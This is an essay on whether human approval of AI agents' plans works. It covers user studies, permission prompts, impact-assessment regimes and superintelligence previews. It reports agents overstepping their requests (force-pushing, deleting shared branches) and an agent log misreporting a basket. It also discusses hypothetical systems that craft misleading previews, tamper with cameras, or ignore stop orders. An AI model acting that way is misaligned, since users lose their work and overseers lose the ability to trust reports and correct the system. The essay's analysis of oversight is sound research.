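In an experiment, 248 people distrusted sound plans about as often as flawed ones. In the study, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), an agent handled six everyday tasks for each person in a simulation, first writing a plan and then carrying it out step by step. Three of the six plans had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent during each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

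Everyone had to say whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome. The table gives the answers of the 127 people who could not edit the plans, because they all judged the same text. The last column shows how often the agent succeeded when nobody could intervene at either stage.

| Task | Quality of the plan | Participants who distrusted it | Agent's success rate without help |
|---|---|---|---|
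| Two currency trades | Flawed | 16% | 0% |
| Paying off a credit card | Flawed | 16% | 78% |
| Booking a television repair | Flawed | 6% | 44% |
| Changing some alarms | Sound | 5% | 95% |
| Booking return flights | Sound | 14% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Sound | 19% | 6% |

On average, people distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the sound ones, so their distrust did not indicate whether a plan was flawed.

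The grading was a little harsh on the participants. The agent usually paid off the credit card despite the flawed plan, so people who trusted that plan were often right about the outcome. The currency trades are a clearer test. The plan put both trades into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a trade. The tutorial had explained this rule, but five in six participants still trusted the plan.

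Approving a sound plan is sometimes not enough. The plan for the Japan trip was correct, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request when carrying it out. When participants could correct individual steps, the success rate rose from about 5% to about 23%.

Letting people edit plans had mixed results. It raised success on the currency trades from zero to between 10% and 13%. But participants also damaged plans that had been fine. Success in changing the alarms fell from about 92% to about 79%, and average plan quality fell slightly. People who could intervene at both stages did best overall, completing 56% of the tasks correctly, but the agent alone completed 54%. Intervening at both stages also took more mental effort.

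The agent used GPT-3.5. Current models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the mistakes that remain are probably harder to see.

One explanation for these results is that people defer to the machine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes automation bias, in which people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own. Both biases make people more likely to approve the plan they are shown. To reduce anchoring, the minister could write down which regions she expects to pay more before she opens the forecast.

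Reviewers also tend to mistake a sensible method for a correct result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge answers that an agent had found on the web. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. They caught 39% of the wrong answers when a flowchart summarised the agent's steps, and 65% when a checklist showed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. The size of this gap is unreliable because the sample was small and the tasks differed between the two displays.

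A plan mostly describes a process, so this weakness should affect plan previews too. The minister might find it reasonable to survey demand, compare routes and choose the cheapest, but never ask whether the survey was accurate.

### Planning together with the agent

Some users help write the plan before they approve it. Magentic-UI, a research system that browses the web for its user, lets people edit its plan before it starts, take over the browser and approve actions that it cannot undo. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, and found that many already worked in a similar way. They discussed the design with the agent, asked it to justify its choices and sometimes wrote the most important piece of code themselves. They also divided large jobs into small ones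 they could test separately.

The developers put effort into planning because they expected it to save time on repairs later. One said he had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and forget it hours later. But they did not always know how much detail the agent needed. If they left out a requirement because any human colleague would have taken it for granted, the agent might not meet it.

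After approving a plan, the developers seldom watched the agent work. When they reviewed the result, many took the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done, which is risky. In one session that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed, a participant asked Magentic-UI to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

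Reviewers may use their time better by checking work at intermediate points than by checking only at the end, because they can catch a mistake before it affects later steps. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that intermediate checks reduced the time needed to finish a task by about 14%, and 81% of participants preferred them.

These studies show that joint planning can save work and help an agent understand what its user wants. They are weaker evidence that joint planning catches dangers, since most of the developers' examples concern software quality.

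### What does an approval cover?

In March 2026 Anthropic described a case in which a user had asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a shared software project). The agent did this by force-pushing, which overwrites the project's recorded history and can destroy other people's work. The user had not mentioned force-pushing. Anthropic's automated check classified it as dangerous but treated the general request as consent to it.

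A program made that mistake, but the same ambiguity exists whenever a person approves a goal and leaves the method to an agent. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work within a project). The agent started deleting branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on his own computer.

"Clean up the PR" describes an aim, and people who agree to an aim normally accept the ordinary ways of achieving it, but not an unusual and irreversible one. A minister who approves "better connections in the valley" has probably agreed to new pylons but not to demolishing a village. An agent that is unsure whether an approval covers a destructive step should name the step and ask again.

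Earlier approvals do not establish that a user consents to a new action either. A user who once let an agent overwrite her own draft has not agreed to let it overwrite a colleague's. Salerno and colleagues likewise point out that an agent can stay within its technical permissions and still exceed what the user intended.

When agents do ask for permission, people often agree to things they never requested. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the tasks the participants had set. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Almost 90% let the assistant call the airport, about a third let it read private messages, and a fifth let it announce publicly that they were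 travelling. Fatigue is unlikely to be the main reason, since there were only 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. A person is entitled to extend her own instructions, and she may be glad that the assistant proposed travel insurance. But other participants approved actions they had earlier said they would never allow. People in one group were asked about 56 such actions and approved 24.

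Before the day began, participants in that group set rules for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing whether the assistant should always act, never act or ask first. They blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, while the people who decided on every action blocked about 60%, even though rules set in advance might be expected to protect people from hasty decisions.

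The rules failed mainly because they postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan cannot say why this group was more permissive when asked. Perhaps having written rules made them feel that they had already been careful. People felt equally in control under all the arrangements, so their sense of control did not show how well they were protected.

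The simulation had no real consequences, and the four categories were broad. A rule against all spending would have blocked the taxi that the participant needed. But forbidding access to private data would have stopped only unrequested actions, and 23 of 35 people still chose "ask first" for that category. They probably wanted to keep the choice open because they did not know what requests would come.

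### Showing consequences

Better approval screens can make people much more discerning. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of which broke the user's original instructions.

| What the screen showed | Catch rate | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16 seconds |
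| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33 seconds |

The best screen displayed the user's original restriction verbatim, followed by one sentence describing what the action would cause. For example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not indicate whether this broke the rules.

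Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but that difference could be due to chance. The harm to legitimate work was small, although volunteers with the best screen also refused about one good request in seven.

Even with the barest screen, the volunteers caught 45% of the bad requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers, though the ones they reviewed were subtler. But reviewing was their only task, and half of the requests they saw were bad. Someone who sees one dangerous request in a thousand while doing other work will probably be less alert. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main problem when violations are rare, and they recommend studies that vary how often violations occur.

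The summary helped least when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. Volunteers with the log and volunteers with the summary each approved 7 of 30 such requests. A one-sentence summary may be too short to explain how several files led to the one the agent wants to send. The grid plan's consequences would pass through many more stages.

A clear summary can also make people too confident. After their study of wrong answers from the web, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the checklist and tested it on another 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the ordinary display, but their overall accuracy hardly changed (77.1%, compared with 72.9%). When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 with the ordinary display.

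The checklist may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers had based it on the agent's own account of its work, so when the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick beside that requirement. Hossain and colleagues drew their summaries from a separate record of what the agent had done. They have not yet tested whether people would notice errors in such a summary.

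## When does an approval become a formality?

An approval has become a formality when a harmful proposal is about as likely to be approved as a safe one. In this kind of ritualized approval, people give and record their approval as required, but their decision hardly depends on what they are approving. The energy minister could read the grid plan on a well-designed screen, wait the required number of days and sign in the right place, but her approval would still be a formality if she would have signed any plan the system sent her.

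A high approval rate does not prove that approval has become a formality, because most proposals may be safe. A test has to compare how an approver treats harmful proposals with how she treats safe ones.

### A test for ritualized approval

Let *p* be the share of proposals that are harmful, *h* the catch rate and *f* the share of safe proposals that the approver refuses. The chance that an approved proposal is harmful is then:

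*p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The numerator is the share of all proposals that are harmful and approved, and the denominator is the share that are approved. If *h* equals *f*, the result is *p*. The approver might as well have refused proposals at random, and her approval is no evidence that a plan is safe.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of an agent's proposals are harmful and that reviewers refuse 3% of the safe ones. The catch rates in the table come from Anthropic's study of paid testers.

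| Reviewer | Catch rate | Harmful proposals approved, out of 100,000 proposals | Chance that an approved proposal is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (everything goes ahead) | 0% | 1,000 | 1.00% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 950 | 0.98% |
| Testers overall | 13.6% | 864 | 0.89% |
| Automated check | 89% | 110 | 0.11% |

At a catch rate of 5%, the reviewers would reject 2,970 safe proposals and 50 harmful ones. The proposals they approved would be almost exactly as dangerous as the ones they received.

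The test applies to a long run of approvals and can't show whether any single one was sincere. It also requires knowing which proposals were harmful, which usually means planting some, as Anthropic did. The formula counts every harmful proposal equally, so it would be unfair to an approver who lets small mistakes through but reliably stops disasters.

The catch rate also doesn't distinguish carelessness from ignorance. A minister who studies the grid plan for a week and misses the flaw has the same catch rate as one who signs it unread. Households get the same blackouts either way, but more time or a stricter duty to read would help only with the second minister.

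### Rare harms are easy to miss

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. Later experiments have repeatedly found the same thing. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each comparison, about half the images in one search contained a target, and far fewer did in the other, most often 2% to 5%. Making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, can raise the share people miss from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

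People in these experiments demanded more evidence before they reported a target, but they did not reliably get worse at telling one from its surroundings. The amount of evidence they demanded rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, although smaller studies found bigger increases and publication bias may have inflated the figure.

Demanding more evidence before refusing a plan can be sensible when harmful plans are rare. Signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, separates how well someone can distinguish two things from how much evidence she wants before acting. Suppose a reviewer catches 84% of harmful plans and refuses 16% of safe ones when half of all plans are harmful. If only 1% are harmful and she wants to make as few mistakes as possible, the theory implies that she should demand so much evidence that she catches only about 10% of harmful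 plans and refuses about one safe plan in 2,000. Her approvals would be close to a formality, although she could distinguish harmful plans from safe ones as well as before.

That policy is right only if approving a harmful plan is no worse than refusing a safe one. If it is 99 times as bad, her original threshold is again the best. A reviewer of dangerous plans should therefore refuse far more readily than someone who is only trying to be right most of the time.

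Experience has the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when searchers were told after every image whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming there was nothing to find. An approver gets similar feedback each time she approves a command and nothing goes wrong.

The problem seems to get worse as targets get rarer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), players of a game searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, they spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A harmful plan from a well-behaved AI system could easily be that rare.

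Professional training doesn't protect people much. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking out for hazards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to answer more slowly. The only one that increased detection was mixing in short periods when targets were common and people got feedback, and it also increased false alarms. An employer who planted bad proposals among an approver's real ones might therefore raise *h* and *f* together.

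Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 members of the public and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention, which changing the threshold would not fix.

All of this research concerns pictures. A harmful plan has no recognisable shape like that of a knife in a suitcase, and a minister spends longer on a plan than a screener spends on a bag. But the results are a reason to expect lower catch rates in real use than in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where half of the requests were bad.

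### Refusing late and signing for protection

A reviewer's threshold also depends on how much she would lose by refusing, which usually grows as a plan advances. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar, when a rival had just started selling a better one. If the project was 90% complete, 85% of people would have spent the last of the research budget on finishing it, compared with 17% who would have spent the same sum if the company had not yet started.

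These decisions were imaginary, and people can have rational reasons not to refuse a real plan. If engineers have already ordered pylons for the minister's transmission line, sending the plan back wastes money and embarrasses whoever ordered them. The same pressure may partly explain why US agencies usually keep the option they preferred in the draft.

Someone who approves a harmful plan may face few consequences. If something goes wrong, they can say they followed the procedure, and the person who proposed the plan can say it was approved. Signing the form helps protect both of them from blame, whatever the plan contains.

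Neither has much reason to ask further questions. If the minister asked which clinics lacked backup generators, learned of one and approved the plan anyway, she would be in more trouble after a death there than if she had never asked. Making her personally liable would improve her approvals only if her liability depended on how well she decided. Otherwise, she might refuse every plan with a visible risk, including good ones, or commission a thick report to prove that she had been careful.

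### Procedures adopted for appearances

Whole organisations can have similar motives. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt a procedure because others regard it as proper, whether or not it helps them work. The procedure brings legitimacy, and with it money and support. But following it closely may get in the way of the work, so the organisation separates the procedure from the work, which sociologists call decoupling. Staff maintain the official procedure but do their jobs as before, and everyone avoids inspecting the results too closely.

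In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power described how auditors, who often cannot judge the work of a hospital or a university directly, check whether it has a system for controlling its own work. The organisation learns to produce records that auditors can check. An auditor of the minister's department could easily confirm that it had logged an approval for every AI plan, but would find it much harder to tell whether any of those approvals was wise.

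The sociologist Lauren Edelman added the courts to this account in her work on American civil rights law, brought together in *Working Law* (2016). Congress banned discrimination at work without specifying in detail what employers had to do. Employers responded with written policies, complaint procedures and equal-opportunity offices, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Judges came to treat these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without examining whether they worked, so employers in effect helped define what the law required of them.

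These theories explain why a procedure can last for decades while doing nothing for the people it was meant to protect, since it may still serve the organisation. But they can be applied too widely, because almost any disappointing procedure looks ceremonial in hindsight, even one that people took seriously but found too difficult. To tell a ceremonial procedure from a difficult one, researchers need to know whether the organisation's decisions vary with what the procedure reveals, which again means comparing *h* with *f*.

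### Algorithmic impact assessments

AI already has a version of the environmental impact statement, the algorithmic impact assessment, in which an organisation describes the likely effects of an automated decision system before using it. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, proposed that public agencies write these assessments. A summary from the Social Science Research Council compares the proposal to environmental impact statements. Under the proposal, officials and the public could review a system before the agency signed any contract for it.

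Impact statements at least predict physical changes that somebody could measure later. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that assessors construct "impacts" to stand in for the harm people experience. They warn that organisations may pick impacts that are easy for them to measure but too remote from the harm. For instance, a benefits office might report its software's error rate but not how long a family went without money after an error.

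*An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst (2021), is the fullest analysis of how such assessments could become formalities. In his account, the assessments are meant to make a system's builders consider its social effects early enough to change it. They are also meant to document the builders' decisions and reasons, so that others can hold the builders accountable and lawmakers can learn from the record.

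Selbst worries mainly that only the builders have the knowledge an assessment needs. A regulator must give them considerable discretion and rely on their good faith, while profit and fear of liability give them reasons to find few problems. He therefore expects the first goal to be hard to achieve in the short term. The second can succeed even if compliance is patchy, and he hopes the habit of documentation will gradually make engineers take social harms more seriously.

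### Canada's questionnaire

Canada is the best place to check such predictions because it has required these assessments since April 2019. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department must complete an assessment before it starts using an automated decision system. It must also publish the result and keep it up to date.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77 points. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels a system is assigned, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". Higher levels bring stricter duties. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a human must make the final decision for systems at the top two levels.

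Departments that score at least 80% on the questions about reducing risk get 15% taken off their risk score. Suppose a system scores 90 points for risk, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it on the third level. If the department reports enough safeguards, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to the second level, where the rule about human decisions no longer applies. The discount may be fair if the safeguards work, but it relies on the department's own description of them.

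The instructions for unknown answers are harder to defend. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious when the question is about a safeguard, because the department gets as little credit as possible, but when the question is about a risk, a danger nobody has investigated counts the same as one that hardly exists. A department can therefore lower its score by not investigating.

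*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares one published assessment, of software that sorts visitor visa applications, with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The immigration department had rated the software's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It reasoned that the software can approve an applicant's eligibility but never refuses anyone, and that officers make every final decision. Officers do not see the sorting rules or the software's analysis, which keeps the software from influencing them but also makes it hard for them to notice when an application has been sorted wrongly.

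Applicants wrote mostly about waiting and about refusals they could not understand. Official processing times had risen from about 210 days to more than 390, and people were trying to plan around job offers and births. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her by November and could not work out whether to apply again. The assessment contains little about how the sorting affects processing, and only 9 of its 65 risk questions call for a long written answer.

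The Reddit posts fit Metcalf and colleagues' warning well. A department can answer every question and still miss the effect that the people concerned talk about most. The posts are not a representative sample, though, and they don't show that the software caused any of the delays or refusals.

### Do departments comply?

Many departments were slow to do the assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* relays a newspaper report from the directive's early days that the only assessment submitted came from the Treasury Board, which wrote the directive. The defence department had failed to do one. By 2024 the total had reached 18, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. The law professor Teresa Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the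 assessments are meant to be available on the government's website, but only some are.

In November 2025 the government published a register of 409 AI systems in 42 federal bodies. The directive applies only to systems that make or support administrative decisions, and 86% of those in the register are for internal use, such as chatbots and search tools for staff. Many of the nearly 400 systems without an assessment may therefore not need one. Nobody outside the government can calculate the compliance rate without knowing how many systems the directive covers.

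Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found that about a quarter of the register's entries don't specify what data the system uses, and that many don't mention any possibility of error. They warn that such a register could become a "performative compliance exercise". Their study covers only what departments wrote, so it can't show how carefully anyone uses the systems.

In the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, officials who oversee the assessments gave a more hopeful account, saying that quality had improved since 2019 but remained uneven. Departments do not have to work with the central team that could help them.

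### The European Union's delayed assessment

The European version is broader as written, but it has not taken effect yet. The EU AI Act's *Article 27* requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk AI system. It also covers companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm might follow and how people will oversee the system. They must then notify a regulator of the results, but they don't need its permission to proceed. The article exempts AI used in critical infrastructure, including electricity supply, so the system running the minister's grid might not need an assessment.

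These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 27 is in the third. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply.

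EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by campaign groups that wanted the European Parliament to reject the amendments, identifies two ways organisations might avoid the work. Companies that sell a system before December 2027 can escape most of the duties unless they later change it substantially. Organisations may also refer to an existing data protection assessment where it covers the same issues. EDRi accepts that this could prevent duplication, but fears that some organisations will declare the old document sufficient and do nothing more. A data protection assessment might thoroughly examine who can see a tenant's file without checking whether the software turns away tenants with disabilities.

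Both predictions are plausible, but neither can be tested until the duty applies. Some countries may also be stricter than the Act. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum and that national authorities are free to demand more from public bodies.

### What a formality can still do

An approval requirement that catches almost no problems can still make plans safer if it leads people to prepare them more carefully. Canadian departments have to consult their lawyers while a system is still a concept, and complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch. A team that has to write down whom its software affects may discover a group it had forgotten and change the design before an official is asked to approve it.

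In the test's terms, preparation lowers *p*, the share of proposals that are harmful, but doesn't change *h*, the reviewers' catch rate. The gain can be large. If the need to prepare a preview halved *p* from 1% to 0.5%, the chance that a proposal approved by the tired reviewers, who have a catch rate of 5%, was harmful would fall to about 0.49%. Without that drop in *p*, they would have to raise their catch rate to about 53% to get the same result.

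The paperwork is also useful to people who had no say in the approval. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who reads Canada's published assessments to find out how software affects decisions about his clients, including whether they can work or must live apart from their spouses. Das and Ahmed's criticism of the visa system also depended on the department's published assessment. These examples support Selbst's view that documentation can be worthwhile even when the assessment has changed nothing. They also partly answer Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who judge disclosure mainly by what it does for the recipient.

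Deterrence is the hardest benefit to demonstrate because abandoned plans leave few traces, as with environmental projects that agencies drop before publishing a draft impact statement. An engineer may drop a reckless plan because she would be ashamed to sign a description of it, and a company may drop one because a journalist could later find the description. Keeping the descriptions secret would remove much of this effect, and so would using a questionnaire vague enough to make a reckless plan look ordinary.

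An approval that means very little can still do harm, because other people may rely on it. Engineers who expect the minister's office to check the grid plan may check it less carefully themselves. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, even a slight drop in the engineers' care would cancel the benefit of having a reviewer. If the share of harmful proposals rose from 1% to a little over 1.12%, the plans the office signed would be as dangerous as unreviewed plans were before the increase.

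## Do the precedents carry over to plans made by a superintelligence?

The safeguards that carry over are mainly those that work before a plan begins, such as giving outsiders time to study it. The right to withdraw mostly does not carry over, because a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people in almost every field) could cause changes that nobody can reverse. In experiments so far, AI help has made people only modestly better at judging questions beyond their expertise.

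### Bostrom's genie and Yudkowsky's Last Judge

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguishes a genie, which carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, from a sovereign, which acts on its own in pursuit of broad and perhaps very long-range aims. If the energy minister told a genie to make the grid cheaper and more reliable, it would do so and stop. A sovereign charged with keeping the country supplied with power might go on to change how people build houses.

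Bostrom suggests in his tenth chapter a genie with a preview, which would predict the most important results of a command and ask for confirmation before carrying it out. He adds that a sovereign could have a preview too, so this is no reason to prefer a genie. The ability to tell a genie to stop is not much of a reason either, because the genie will ignore the order if finishing the current command has become its final goal.

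Bostrom returns to the idea three chapters later. He imagines that designers first build an oracle, a system that only answers questions, and ask it what a planned sovereign would do. They could look at pictures of the future, statistics on how many sentient beings would exist and how well they would live, and biographies of a few random inhabitants. The oracle could also report things nobody had thought to ask about. If it forecast a disaster, the designers could scrap the sovereign's code and try again.

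He concludes that using such a preview would be prudent if one were available. But he would give the reviewer only a simple veto, and would abandon the whole project after a few refusals. In his view, the purpose is much more to prevent catastrophe than to perfect every detail.

Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) discussed a similar veto. It proposed that a superintelligence should begin by acting on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, but only where those wishes agreed. The superintelligence's designers might be wrong about where this would lead, so they could appoint a tolerant, broad-minded Last Judge to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no.

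Yudkowsky was unsure whether it was wise to let someone preview an AI's plan and veto it, and asked, "should the past have a veto over the future?" If Americans in 1800 had seen the year 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He thinks something about any good future will horrify people today. A Last Judge, the person holding the veto, might see grieving parents in the forecast, read a sophisticated moral argument for whatever had caused their grief, and have to decide whether to shut the system down. Yudkowsky did not expect to get ten such questions right himself.

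Like Bostrom, he would limit the number of refusals. He thinks designers may switch the system off before its final launch but must not steer it towards an outcome they like, and he allows them about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives someone log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, and choosing among 16 gives them four. A judge with unlimited vetoes could therefore keep refusing until the outcome suited her, and would in effect be designing everyone's future.

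A later essay, *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, argues that the safeguard does not make it less urgent to decide what an AI should aim at. That seems right, since an AI would act on its original aims if the judge made a mistake or if somebody launched it without a judge.

### Previews written to win approval

Party leaders in Congress already choose which facts to show their members, but they must guess what will persuade those members. A superintelligence could predict this far more accurately. If its training rewarded approval, it would favour whatever kind of preview won approval, honest or not.

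*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, another essay by Yudkowsky, illustrates the problem with an imaginary time machine called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until the user gets a chosen result. If it resets 99% of the time when a coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, the odds of tails rise from even to 99 to 1. Suppose the user has a button to press if she regrets the result, and the machine avoids futures in which she presses it. This makes the press unlikely but doesn't prevent the regret, because a future in which she cannot reach the button meets the condition just as well.

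A minister's veto has the same weakness. Suppose she would refuse 90% of the harmful plans that her engineers could write. If a system drafts thousands of plans and submits only those it predicts she will approve, the harmful plans she sees will come from the other 10%, and she will refuse almost none of them, although she is as careful as before. Testing her with planted harmful plans written by engineers would not reveal the problem, because she would still refuse 90% of those.

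This case is extreme because it assumes that the system predicts her perfectly and has no aversion to harm. A system with good aims could use the same skill to find the explanation she would understand best. But she could not tell the two systems apart by how convincing their previews were.

### The camera and the missing diamond

A preview can be accurate in everything it shows and still omit the most important fact. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center, an American research organisation, gives the example of a diamond in a vault. The diamond's owner has several cameras and a model that is excellent at predicting what they will record over the next hour. The model might predict pictures of a diamond because the diamond will be safe, but it might also predict them because a thief will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake.

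The danger grows when a planning program searches for actions that lead to good pictures. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains that some of the actions the program finds may work by tampering with the cameras. A model that predicts the pictures correctly may have to represent the tampering internally, even though the pictures do not show it. Researchers call such information latent knowledge, and the problem is how to train the model to report it.

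Trainers could ask the model whether the diamond is still there, but they can only reward answers they believe. A model could earn a perfect score by reporting its own best estimate, or by reporting what a person watching the cameras would conclude. The two methods give the same answers whenever the trainers can see the truth, but when the camera footage misleads them, they reward the wrong answer.

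When ARC invited solutions to ELK in 2022, it had not found one that worked in the worst case. ARC wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that, for every training strategy it had considered, it could describe a case where the model gave a clearly wrong answer to a simple question despite having the information to answer correctly. ARC added that such failures might never happen in practice.

The grid plan could contain a failure of this kind. Suppose it replaces every household's electricity meter, and the new meters do not record power cuts shorter than ten minutes. Recorded blackouts fall by half, as forecast, but people lose power as often as before. The minister would discover this if she asked about the meters, but a large plan could contain thousands of similar details, and a search for plans with good forecasts would tend to find the ones whose forecasts are good because of such details.

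A system may also omit something important without meaning to hide it. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, considers a genie that tries to be helpful but is wrong about its user's values. The future is too big to describe in full, so the genie has to summarise it without knowing which details would upset her. The notes conclude that a preview helps mainly when the AI suspects that something might bother people but isn't sure.

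Patients can partly protect themselves from such omissions. A violinist offered a new drug can ask what it might do to her fingers, even if the doctor doesn't know she plays. She knows what she cares about and roughly how drugs can harm people. But someone looking at a forecast of an unfamiliar society may not know what to ask.

### Forecasts that change what people want

Doctors generally assume that information helps patients act on their own values, but a detailed view of the future might change the viewer's values. A minister might refuse a good future because it shocked her, as Yudkowsky feared, or come to like a bad one because she had spent an hour reading about its happiest inhabitants.

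If the system chooses which biographies a reviewer reads and in what order, two accurate previews of the same plan could lead her to opposite decisions. Her approval would then depend more on the presentation than on the plan. Researchers could test for this by showing several groups of people accurate previews of the same plan, each arranged differently. If the groups disagreed, nobody should treat one group's approval as final, though the test could not show which group was right.

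Bostrom has a different worry, that people who saw the outcome in advance might refuse to accept it. Opposing groups might agree to let a superintelligence work out what humanity would want because each expects the answer to favour its own side, but a preview could show some of them that they had lost. He also thinks people who could inspect every detail might choose a future that fitted their present ideas too closely and left no room for surprise.

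These are real drawbacks, but keeping the outcome secret seems worse. The losers would still have to live with the result, and would have lost their chance to object. If an agreement lasts only because people don't know what they agreed to, their consent is far from informed.

### One approval for billions of people

A patient can give up only her own protections. Under the same rule, a plan that affects the whole world would need everyone's consent. That cannot work, because if each of eight billion people had a veto and only one in a million used it, about 8,000 people would refuse and no plan would go ahead.

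Some people would therefore have to decide for others. The minister does this already, but her authority comes from an office, and voters and courts can constrain her. A Last Judge appointed by programmers would have no such authority over the people of other countries, let alone over future generations. Such a judge might prevent a disaster, which would be a good reason to appoint one, but the judge's approval would not mean that humanity had consented.

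Yudkowsky tries to build collective choice into the system's aims instead. He would consider how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and settled preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. But he accepts that a large majority might still want to disenfranchise everyone else. He relies on the Last Judge to veto that outcome and refuses to rule it out in advance with a list of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on humanity.

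That makes a minority's safety depend on one person's reaction to a forecast. Democracies usually protect minorities more than this, for example through constitutional rights that an ordinary majority cannot remove. Yudkowsky is right that programmers have no special authority to write such rights, but they have no more authority to leave them out, and many governments have already agreed on some basic ones.

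### Decisions that nobody can reverse

A trial participant can leave, Congress can repeal a law, and President Nixon could stop the partly built Florida canal. Yudkowsky expects that the designers will eventually set their system irrevocably in motion and have no further special role, so whoever approves that step will have to be right in advance.

The approver would also have less evidence of how reliable the forecaster is. Auditors of impact statements can compare old predictions with finished dams and roads, but nobody can check a forecast of the next century before approving it. The system could first build a record on smaller forecasts, which would be good evidence if it made its large forecasts in the same way.

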